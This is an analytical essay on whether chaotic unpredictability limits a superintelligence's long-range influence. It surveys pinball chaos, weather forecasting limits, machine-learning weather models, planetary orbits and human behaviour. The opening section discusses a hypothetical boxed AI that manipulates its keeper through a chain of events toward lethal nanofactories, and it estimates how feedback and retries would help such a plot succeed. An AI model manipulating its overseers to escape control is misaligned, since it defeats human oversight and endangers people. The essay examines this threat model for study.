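# Does a superintelligence's limited knowledge of the present limit how far it can steer the future?

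## What is being claimed, and what would it mean for it to be true?

A superintelligence is an agent with far more cognitive ability than any human. Writers disagree about how much such an agent could do, and part of the disagreement is about how far into the future it could steer events. No agent, however intelligent, knows the present state of the world exactly, and in many systems a small error about the present grows until forecasts become useless. Some writers infer that a superintelligence could shape the near future but not the distant one. Others reply that better measurements would let it predict further ahead, or that it would have little need to predict far ahead if it kept observing the world and correcting its actions. The dispute involves the physics of chaotic systems (systems in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially while the motion stays bounded),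 the mathematics of control, and the record of human forecasting.

A story told among people who worry about AI makes the dispute concrete. An AI in a sealed computer can only talk to its keeper. It chooses a remark that makes him use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a sequence of events that no human could understand, which ends with nanofactories, machines that build things molecule by molecule, that have the power to kill everyone. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejects the story as ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on a chaotic system whose future no intelligence can predict. The group admits in a footnote that it never found the story in writing, and it grants that for many people little depends on it. Refuting the story therefore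 doesn't refute anyone in particular, but the story does isolate one way of acting on the future, which is to start a long chain of events with a small, carefully chosen action.

The AI in the story makes one remark and then learns nothing more, so that remark must set up everything that has to go right later. This is one-shot steering, which engineers call open-loop control, and it means acting without using any observation made along the way. If the AI instead talked to the keeper every day, heard how the last conversation turned out and chose its next remark accordingly, it would be steering with feedback. This is also called closed-loop control, and it means observing repeatedly and adjusting each action to what has been observed.

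Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the plot has fifty links and each attempt at a link has an independent 90 per cent chance of working as intended. An AI that tries each link only once has about a 0.5 per cent chance of completing the plot. If it can notice a failed link and retry it up to twice, each link has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding and the whole plot about a 95 per cent chance, even though the AI predicts no further ahead. Real failures do not always allow another attempt, since a keeper who grows suspicious may switch the machine off.

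### The limiting argument

Without the nanofactories, the case for a limit runs as follows.

1. No agent knows the present state of the world exactly.
2. In many of the systems that matter, small errors about the present grow rapidly.
3. Long-range forecasts of those systems therefore fail, however intelligent the forecaster.
4. An agent can plan for a distant outcome only if it can forecast what its actions will lead to.
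5. So there is a cap on the long-run influence of any agent, a superintelligence included.

"State" here means everything about a system at one moment that, together with the system's laws, fixes or constrains what happens next. For a pinball, this is just its position, velocity and spin. Nobody has a complete list of what the state of a national economy includes, let alone measurements of it all.

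Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue for the forecasting premises at some length in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They define a superintelligence as an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or with unlimited computing power, memory and bandwidth, that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on such an agent also applies to every weaker one. However, anyone arguing against the premises can't assume that what this agent could do is also possible for a machine people could actually build.

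Heninger and Johnson then ask how much "headroom" there is above human skill. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because it is so easy that nearly everyone learns to force a draw. Chess has much more, since machines have long played far better than the best humans. Heninger and Johnson are interested in tasks with a "low ceiling", which are so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well. The example at AI Impacts is planning a shot in pinball. According to the calculation in Heninger (2023), *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the table's disks in twelve bounces. Heninger and Johnson argue that a provably chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence, and that intelligence is "much less useful" to an agent that cannot make better predictions to plan on.

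"Much less useful" is a weaker claim than a cap on influence. The two authors also concede that many tasks still have ample headroom. They accept that in relatively simple chaotic systems one can predict the statistics of the motion (its averages and typical patterns) long after the details have become unpredictable, and that a superintelligence might be better at this than people are. But in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and in others the starting point decides which of several quite different patterns the system falls into. They say better measurement also helps, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold cut in the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

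The companion page at AI Impacts gives further reasons for caution. Many of the things people care about involve so many variables that it is hard to prove when, or whether, they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove a system's chaos, make it irrelevant, or choose which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. The page also expresses doubt that humans aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman conclude. The five-step argument thus goes further than Heninger and Johnson do.

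*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to a blunter version of the argument, which concludes that superintelligence is impossible. The essay objects that the same reasoning would make humans impossible too, yet humans exist and carry out plans. This refutes the claim of impossibility, but it is weaker against the claim that there is a cap on how far a superintelligence can steer the future, because humans might live under the same cap and already be close to it. The essay answers that this would require humanity to have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, and argues that there is no principled reason to believe so. That seems right, but it is an argument from the absence of evidence, and the essay doesn't estimate how much structure remains.

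### Laplace's intelligence, and two replies to the argument

Heninger and Johnson present their essay as an answer to an idea two centuries old. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in *Essay on probabilities* that the present state of the universe is the effect of its previous state and the cause of the one that follows. He imagined an intelligence that knew, for one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being in it, and was vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. The philosopher Rom Harré, in *Pierre Simon de Laplace*, interprets Laplace as believing that the only obstacle to complete knowledge of the world was ignorance of initial conditions.

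Laplace asked for both complete data and the power to analyse them. Unlimited computing power supplies only the analysis, and Heninger and Johnson focus on the missing data. They leave open whether exact knowledge of the present would yield exact knowledge of the future. Even if it would, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present need not yield approximate knowledge of its future, except for a short time. Any physical agent has only approximate knowledge, because instruments have finite precision, theories have proved reliable only where people have tested them, calculations involve rounding, and outside forces affect the system.

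One reply is that the limit is a matter of degree. In an idealised chaotic system, a forecast can reach any given date with some finite accuracy of measurement, so an agent with better instruments can always forecast further ahead. Heninger and Johnson would answer that better measurement extends the forecast only a little, and that no instrument removes the uncertainty due to heat and quantum effects at the smallest scales.

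Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with them about the limits of forecasting, even though he expects AI to speed up science enormously. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he says that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict "only marginally further ahead" in a chaotic system such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He lists this among several limits on what intelligence can do, along with slow experiments, missing data, constraints from human society and the laws of physics. But he also expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time. His position is consistent, and it shows that one can grant the premises about forecasting without accepting the conclusion about influence.

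The other reply is that plans don't need long forecasts. One reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong called the inference a non sequitur, because the calculation concerns a ball bouncing with no player present and so doesn't imply a limit on the player's skill. AI Impacts itself notes that a pinball player can do better by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it stays out of the most chaotic parts of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another. Its swing can be chaotic, but rapid vibration can force it to stand upright. This works without feedback, because the vibration changes the system so that small errors no longer grow, and nobody needs to know which way the pendulum was about to fall.

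### Predicting and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would be lethally dangerous, define an intelligence by the work it does and divide that work into prediction and steering. They draw this distinction in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Prediction is saying in advance which states will occur, or how probable each one is. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it can be scored objectively, by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks an outcome is 80 per cent likely does best by saying so, whereas a score proportional to the probability would reward claiming certainty every time. The rule also gives a precise meaning to "prediction horizon", the time after which a forecast scores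 no better than a simple baseline. For weather, the usual baseline is the historical average for the place and season, and Heninger and Johnson put the horizon at about ten days.

Unlike prediction, steering depends on a choice of destination. Two excellent forecasters with the same information will tend to agree, but two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will try to bring about different results. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction between steering and prediction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and fixes how they trade off. The theorem is about consistent choice and does not establish how far into the future an agent can steer.

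For that purpose steering needs a definition that refers to results. An agent steers when it acts so that the future falls within a chosen set of outcomes more often than it otherwise would. Write G for the chosen set at some later date. The amount of steering is then the difference

P(G, given the agent's way of acting) − P(G, without it).

Under this definition, steering comes in degrees, and the agent need not know which member of G will occur. Steering also requires more than changing the future. In a chaotic world, almost any act, even a cough, changes the distant future, but the person who coughs has not made any chosen outcome more likely.

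Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate steering with the chess program Stockfish, which drives the game toward checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. Because Stockfish receives each reply before it picks its next move, it can win without predicting at the opening where the pieces will stand forty moves later. Chess makes this easier because the whole board is visible and the rules never change. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good prediction itself takes steering, because a forecaster has to design experiments, build apparatus and change course when, for example, its magnets turn out too weak. An agent can therefore partly control how much it knows about the present.

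### Three readings of the cap

With these terms in hand, "a cap on long-run influence" turns out to be ambiguous between claims of very different strength.

The mildest claim is that, beyond some horizon, no agent can predict the exact state of a chaotic system any better than the baseline does. Heninger and Johnson argue for this claim more directly than for the others. By itself, it does not limit steering. Someone who unplugs a pinball machine knows what the score will be in an hour, although he could not have forecast the next dozen bounces.

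A bolder claim is that there is a limit to how far ahead a single act now can steer. If the agent makes no further observations, the difference between the two probabilities would shrink toward zero as the date of G gets later. This is very plausible for the remark to the keeper, but it is not true of every act. A hunter who kills the last breeding pair of a species ensures that the species will be absent for a long time, however chaotic the ecology around it. A person who installs a thermostat and leaves the house for good is harder to classify, because he acts only once but leaves behind a device that goes on observing the temperature and correcting it.

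To confine a superintelligence, limited knowledge of the present would have to cap how far an agent can steer while it keeps acting, and the argument for a limit is weakest here. An agent that keeps observing renews its knowledge of the present, so its errors start again from a small value each time instead of growing without interruption. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that unpredictable people "might still be controllable", on two conditions. The controller must be able to send signals of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must send them faster than the errors grow. Weather might partly meet these conditions, for instance through cloud seeding that someone readjusts every day. AI Impacts is pessimistic about the human brain, because the disturbances may be atomic in scale and lie inside the skull, and it concludes that nobody could completely control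 a brain. But steering doesn't require complete control. An agent that wants a signature on a contract only has to make one coarse outcome more likely, and it can ignore most of what the neurons do along the way.

The premises of these claims need to be tested separately because each rests on a different kind of evidence. None of these writers disputes that knowledge of the present is imperfect. How fast errors in that knowledge grow has to be measured, and it varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts estimates that the characteristic time for this growth is typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons and probably tens of millions of years for the churning of the Earth's mantle.

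## How quickly does ignorance of the present spoil a forecast?

In a chaotic system, a small error about the present grows much as a debt does at compound interest. It multiplies by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time, so an error that doubles every day is eight times larger after three days and about a thousand times larger after ten. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate of this growth. If the error at the start has size δ, then after a time t it has grown to about

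δ × e^(λt).

An error that doubles every day has a λ of about 0.69 per day, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Suppose a forecaster can put up with an error of size Δ and no more. The forecast fails at the time T when the growing error reaches Δ, that is, when δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is the error the forecaster would make by simply guessing the historical average, then T is the prediction horizon defined earlier.

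The horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error δ but is inversely proportional to λ, so halving λ would double the horizon, while halving δ adds only one doubling time. Better measurement helps much more when motion is not chaotic. If someone misjudges the steady speed of a train by one kilometre per hour, the forecast of its position is off by one kilometre after an hour and by ten after ten hours, so measuring the speed ten times more accurately makes the forecast good for ten times as long. In a chaotic system, the same improvement adds only a fixed amount of time.

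The formula describes an average. Errors grow faster in some states of a system than in others, which is one reason some weeks of weather are easier to forecast. Errors also stop growing once they are as large as the system allows. For example, the error in a pinball's predicted position can't be larger than the table.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger analyses an idealised pinball table. It has three disks with a radius R of 2 centimetres, placed at the corners of a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, so the ball moves straight between disks, and it loses no speed when it hits one.

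Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance δ apart. They strike it at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least δ/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2δ/R. By the time they cross the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as before. With Heninger's dimensions that factor is 5, and it applies at every bounce, so after N bounces the balls are at least 5^N times δ apart. If we measure time in bounces, λ is therefore ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

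An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres in the ball's position, about the diameter of an atom, grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres, which can be enough to make the difference between hitting the middle of a disk and missing it. This calculation understates the error because glancing hits magnify it more than fivefold and because Heninger assumes that the ball's direction is known exactly.

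A player who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can foresee about two bounces, and one who knows it to within a thousandth of a millimetre can foresee about six. Measuring a million times more precisely always adds ln(1,000,000)/ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces, whether the player starts with millimetre precision and two bounces or with atomic precision and twelve.

### Is there always a measurement good enough?

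The claim that some finite precision suffices for any horizon is true of the simple formula. Rearranged, the formula gives the precision that a forecast of length T requires:

δ = Δ × e^(−λT).

This is a positive number for every T. Each further bounce requires only about 0.7 more decimal digits of precision, so a forecast of a hundred bounces needs the starting position to about 72 decimal places of a metre. A cheap computer can store and calculate with numbers of that length. But 10⁻⁷² metres is more than fifty orders of magnitude smaller than an atomic nucleus, and no physical object has a position that well defined.

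The claim therefore fails wherever physics sets a minimum for δ. Heninger sets that minimum at the diameter of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum cannot both be arbitrarily small. But an atom's diameter overstates the quantum limit for something as heavy as a pinball. Fixing the position of a standard steel ball, which weighs about 80 grams, to within an atom's diameter leaves its velocity uncertain by as little as 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, far too little to matter over twelve bounces. If the ball travels at one metre per second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the next disk, which puts the horizon at about 22 bounces.

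Heat sets a coarser limit on precision. At room temperature, random thermal motion gives a free ball of this weight an unpredictable velocity of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, enough to shift it by a tenth of an atom's diameter between one disk and the next. That brings the forecast horizon back to about 13 bounces, unless someone cools the table. Heninger's figure is therefore about right at room temperature, though not for the reason he gives. His broader conclusion hardly depends on the mistake, because making the minimum uncertainty ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

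Doing the calculation in quantum mechanics from the start doesn't help either. As Heninger explains in an appendix, the ball's wave function begins as a narrow packet around one position and spreads at the same exponential rate as the classical error. After a dozen or two bounces, it covers much of the table. The forecaster then has a probability for each place the ball might be, and more computing power doesn't narrow these down.

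The formula can also fail because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in a fluid with swirls of many sizes, smaller errors grow faster. A small swirl turns over quickly, so an error about it soon spoils the forecast of swirls twice as large. These in turn spoil the forecast of the next size up, and so on until the error reaches the largest motions in the fluid.

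A scaling argument in the physicist Tim Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* shows what follows. In three-dimensional turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies the time it takes to turn over by about 0.63. If the largest eddies take a time τ, and an error needs about one turnover to climb each step, then an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches the top after

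τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

There are infinitely many steps, but their total length is finite. A forecaster who knows every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would extend the forecast by only about one per cent by learning all the smaller ones too. Lorenz concluded that the range of prediction "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Beyond chaos* (2025), a paper on turbulence, quotes this line to distinguish his idea from ordinary chaos. For the forecast horizon to stay finite as the initial error shrinks to zero, the Lyapunov exponent has to be infinite.

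An infinite exponent is of little use for calculation, so *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) uses a "finite-size" Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate for errors of a given size. As the error shrinks, this rate settles at λ in ordinary chaos but keeps rising in idealised turbulence. The outcome then remains random even in the limit where both the initial error and any outside noise shrink to nothing, which physicists call spontaneous stochasticity.

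We don't know for certain that real fluids behave this way. Mathematicians have proved it for several toy models, but nobody has proved it for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Palmer connects the question with the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem about those equations. In real air, viscosity also smooths away eddies smaller than roughly a millimetre, and below that size the simple formula applies again. By then errors are growing so fast that another tenfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by seconds at most.

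### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather forecasts have improved steadily for half a century. A 2015 review by Peter Bauer and colleagues puts the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The horizon formula predicts this steady progress if better instruments and models cut the error by a constant factor each decade. In a note, Heninger and Johnson guess at something similar, that exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

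The usual estimate of the limit on weather forecasts is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure, which is often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of roughly two weeks. In one later simulation, cutting today's initial error tenfold extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In others, which began from almost identical states, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging over many forecasts gave some skill up to about 23 days. The exact limit therefore depends on the region and on what counts as skill.

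The most direct recent test of whether there is such a limit is in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* by the meteorologists Selz and Craig (2026). They use "butterfly effect" only for Lorenz's 1969 claim that tiny errors grow so fast that the forecast horizon stays finite. They made five slightly different versions of the weather of 26 June 2021. In one set of runs, the versions differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty about the atmosphere. In others, they reduced the differences in steps, down to a thousandth of that amount. They ran ICON, a German weather model that solves the physical equations, for 45 days from each version and recorded when the five forecasts of high-altitude winds differed by a set amount.

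As the initial differences shrank to about a tenth of their full size, the horizon lengthened in proportion to the logarithm of the reduction, as in the simple formula. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A three-day run on a much finer grid, with cells 2.5 kilometres wide, shows why. Starting from the smallest differences, the variance among the simulated winds grew about 100,000-fold in the first twelve hours, mostly where there was heavy rain. Small storms decorrelated first, and their outflow and gravity waves spread the differences to larger scales. After about two days, the growth slowed to roughly one doubling a day.

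This finding rests on runs that all began on a single date, and the flattening comes from coarser grids because 45-day runs on the finest one needed too much computing power. The figure of 12 to 13 days also depends on the chosen threshold for tolerable disagreement. In addition, Lorenz's series does not shrink at scales above about 400 kilometres, where the distribution of the winds' energy makes large and small eddies turn over at about the same speed. A finite horizon for the large weather systems therefore has to come from the fast growth of errors in smaller storms.

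If Selz and Craig are right, forecasters' errors are still large enough for ordinary chaos, rather than the butterfly effect, to dominate. A superintelligence with ten times better knowledge of the present atmosphere could therefore forecast about three days further ahead. A second tenfold improvement would add noticeably less, and later ones almost nothing.

Machine-learning weather models might seem to offer an independent check on whether the atmosphere has a built-in limit to prediction, because they are trained on decades of past weather instead of being programmed with the laws of physics. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), they have outperformed the best physical models for up to ten days ahead. If they have no built-in limit, the atmosphere may have none either. In an earlier pilot study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based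 Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested one such model, Pangu-Weather, and found no sign of the fast initial growth of small differences. After three days, the spread among forecasts that started from tiny differences was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

Selz and Craig's larger test covered six machine-learning models. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the forecast horizon kept lengthening at a constant rate as the initial differences shrank, which would imply that the atmosphere can be predicted arbitrarily far ahead. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, had a limit of about 15 days, but the fast error growth behind it was numerical noise, scattered evenly over the map and unrelated to rainfall. In two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when they ran the models on a different kind of processor. Chen and colleagues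 studied four models built to produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in all four spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models were poor at reproducing the rapid small-scale growth that starts the butterfly effect.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, propose an explanation. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models represent the average effect of those motions on larger weather systems without the errors they would introduce. The researchers tested this in a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the butterfly effect fairly well, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Versions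 of Pangu-Weather with different time steps differ in the same way. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps showed something much more like the butterfly effect but was useful for only 2.0 days.

A forecaster can predict large things more accurately by ignoring small ones, and a superintelligence could do the same. But the AI weather model Pangu-Weather does not represent small eddies, so it cannot be used to measure how quickly errors in them spoil a forecast. Its seemingly endless forecast horizon is therefore no evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted indefinitely far ahead.

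### Fitting a month of weather with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would let a model follow the real weather for much longer, rather than how quickly two simulated atmospheres drift apart.

One study ran the weather model GraphCast from standard reconstructions of the atmosphere's state at 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. It compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, and made a small change in that direction. It repeated this hundreds of times for each starting time, fitting the forecast to two days of weather at first and eventually to fourteen. The adjusted starting states cut the error of the ten-day forecast by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Most of the adjustments were no larger than the errors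 that such reconstructions typically contain.

For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days. They had to use numbers with more digits because longer fits needed finer adjustments, as the horizon formula implies. The resulting forecasts of the pressure pattern in the middle atmosphere stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill until day 33.

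No forecaster could have used these starting states, because calculating them requires knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and call their result an existence proof. It matters for theory because, they argue, if small-scale errors really made the large-scale weather unpredictable after two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good month-long forecast. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large patterns only weakly.

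It is hard to know how far to trust this inference. Tiny changes to a chaotic model's starting state produce very different months of weather, and one of those months might match the real one even if details missing from the model helped determine the real weather. A good fit is still not trivial, because the starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month it has to reproduce. But consecutive weather maps are very similar, so the month contains far fewer independent facts than numbers.

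A better check is to try the adjusted states in a different model, where they helped much less. After four days they had reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent, but they reduced Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, its largest improvement. Some of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for faults in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights to fit the later weather. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. The fit alone therefore does not show whether the original error lay in the description of the atmosphere or in the model.

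The follow-up also tested a remedy. GraphCast's starting state could change only if the change also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and any other correction had to be made to GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two models' average improvements then narrowed from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. This suggests that the method can find real errors in the description of the atmosphere, although it still uses the later weather to find them.

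Selz and Craig, who mention the 2025 paper as an alternative view, regard physical models as more reliable on this question. Their judgement seems safer for now, because those models at least contain the processes in dispute. But the hindsight experiments make it harder to treat two weeks as a fixed physical limit on forecasts. For an agent whose plans span decades, it makes little difference whether the weather becomes unpredictable after two weeks or five.

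### The slow chaos of the planets

The orbits of the planets, long the model of a predictable system, are chaotic too. In 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would become 150 metres after ten million years, which hardly matters. After a hundred million years it would be 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a forecaster could not tell where on its orbit the Earth was.

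How far ahead we can forecast grows with the logarithm of our precision for both pinballs and planets, but the same proportional gain in precision extends the two forecasts by very different amounts of time. The table lists the simple formula's result for each system and the obstacles to achieving it.

| System | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Gain from a million times better measurement, by the simple formula | What interferes |
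|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised pinball | 1.4 bounces | 8.6 bounces | Heat, then quantum uncertainty |
| Large-scale weather | About 3 days | About 20 days | Faster growth of very small errors |
| Inner planets | 10 million years | 60 million years | Chaotic motion of large asteroids |

Ceres and Vesta, two of the largest asteroids, disturb each other's orbits and pull very slightly on the Earth. Laskar and colleagues found in 2011 that the asteroids' motion becomes unpredictable much sooner than the planets', and that this limits precise calculations of the shape of the Earth's orbit to about 60 million years. Proof that a system is chaotic is therefore little help in judging whether the chaos will matter to a planner. An agent that wants to know where Mars will be in a thousand years can ignore the solar system's chaos.

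### What stays predictable after the horizon

Some facts about the future can be predicted even where chaos is fast. In Heninger's idealised game, nobody can predict where the ball will be after a thousand bounces, but it will still be moving at exactly its launch speed, because it loses no energy when it hits a disk. Physicists call such a quantity conserved. Errors about a conserved quantity don't grow, so a measurement made today is just as accurate a million bounces later.

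Averages also remain predictable. Someone who launches ten thousand balls between the three disks cannot predict the path of any one ball for long, but can work out in advance roughly what proportion will still be bouncing there after each further collision. In many simple chaotic systems, the proportion of time spent in each region settles to the same value from almost any starting point, so a forecast beyond the horizon becomes a forecast of long-run frequencies. This is how a forecaster in London can say in March that the following January will probably be colder than the following July, without knowing what the weather will be on any day in either month.

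Some variables change more slowly than the details of the weather but are not fixed like its long-run averages. The surface temperature of the ocean shifts over months, and a warm patch in the tropical Pacific alters the odds of a wet or dry season on several continents long after the forecast for any single day has failed. A forecaster can sometimes build a coarser model that tracks only the slow variables and represents the fast ones by their average effect.

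Statistical forecasts also fail when the statistics depend on something unpredictable. This happens in multistable chaos, where a system's starting point selects one of several patterns of motion. For example, a pinball table might have two separate clusters of disks, one of which scores far more points than the other. A player who knows each cluster perfectly still cannot predict the average score if the error in the launch is too large to tell which cluster the ball will enter. Statistical forecasts also fail in non-stationary chaos, where the pattern of motion drifts over time. If an erratic motor kept moving the disks, the last hour's scores would be a poor guide to the next hour's.

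Past records are also a poor guide to conditions unlike any they contain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to evidence that machine-learning weather models struggle with unprecedented extremes, and that simple data-driven models with missing variables fail to reproduce how a system responds to outside changes. A forecaster who knows the equations can do better by calculating how, for instance, more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will shift the averages.

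Some regularities can persist even in non-stationary or multistable chaos. For example, the energy of a turbulent fluid is divided among large and small eddies in a regular way, although no one can forecast the individual eddies. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed, but they deny that it could recover the far greater detail that the chaos has made unpredictable.

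## How far ahead can people and AI systems foresee human affairs?

An agent that wants to steer the distant future has to account for people, who are harder to forecast than planets, partly for reasons other than chaos. People invent things, keep secrets and change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Their brains may also be fast chaotic systems.

### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts collects measurements of how quickly nervous systems amplify small uncertainties. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings from whole human brains during epileptic seizures, uncertainty doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts infers from such figures that, wherever a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

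This confuses the time an error takes to double with the horizon, which is the time it takes to grow too large to tolerate. By the horizon formula, a copy's starting error of a millionth of the tolerable error would reach that limit after about twenty doublings, or six to ten seconds if errors grew as fast as they do in a seizure. That is still far too short to predict what a person will do next year.

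A more serious doubt is whether healthy brains are chaotic on this scale. Heninger and Johnson report in their survey that researchers disagree. Some find signs of chaos in ordinary EEG readings, which record the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull, but others can produce similar readings from random noise. Heninger and Johnson also know of no evidence that molecules in the human brain amplify quantum effects, although such amplification seems to help birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Chaos can also stop, as it does in the neurons that process smell in a rabbit. They fire chaotically until the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, and then they settle into a regular rhythm.

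AI Impacts gives three reasons why people remain partly predictable. The relevant parts of a brain may not be behaving chaotically, the chaos may have stable statistics, and a human forecaster can use his own similar brain to imagine what someone else will do. Much of what a planner needs to know is predictable. Fine detail in the neurons may determine how a commuter greets a colleague, but he comes to work on Monday because he has a contract and rent to pay. Chaos in the brain spoils a long forecast of human affairs only where small neural differences affect larger events, as when one frightened officer decides whether to fire on a crowd.

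### Popper on predicting discoveries

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave roughly the following argument, which doesn't depend on physics.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

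The second premise is almost a matter of logic, because anyone who could have explained in 1930 how a transistor works would have invented it then. Popper held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. He still allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

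The difficulty of predicting discoveries limits an agent that makes the discoveries itself less than it limits humans. A superintelligence decades ahead of human science would know much of what humans were about to discover, and it could decide when to release its own inventions. But it could not know today what it will discover next year, and since it would presumably discover things faster than we do, its picture of the next century might also go out of date faster. Some discoveries also depend on experiments whose results it could not work out by thought alone. If several such agents of similar ability were competing, each would have to account for what the others might discover.

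A rival's unforeseen discovery can wreck an agent's plan, whereas the agent's own discoveries usually give it more options. People can also predict that a discovery will come without knowing its content. For decades, chip makers forecast that they would fit more transistors on a chip long before they knew how. Popper's argument therefore limits detailed forecasts of a world in which knowledge is growing, but it doesn't show that an agent's aims will fail.

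Forecasts of discovery have gone badly in at least one field, AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, which Alexander counts among their misses. Some of the experts he consulted do not think AI progress is especially hard to forecast. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so several misses may amount to one large error.

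### Facts that people hide, or have never written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which vessel is half empty this week and an estate agent knows which owner is desperate to sell, but a central planner has no list of such facts.

Missing a few facts can make a forecast badly wrong. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and soon all hundred are rioting. If somebody who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needs one, the first person breaks windows alone, even though no opinion poll could tell the two crowds apart.

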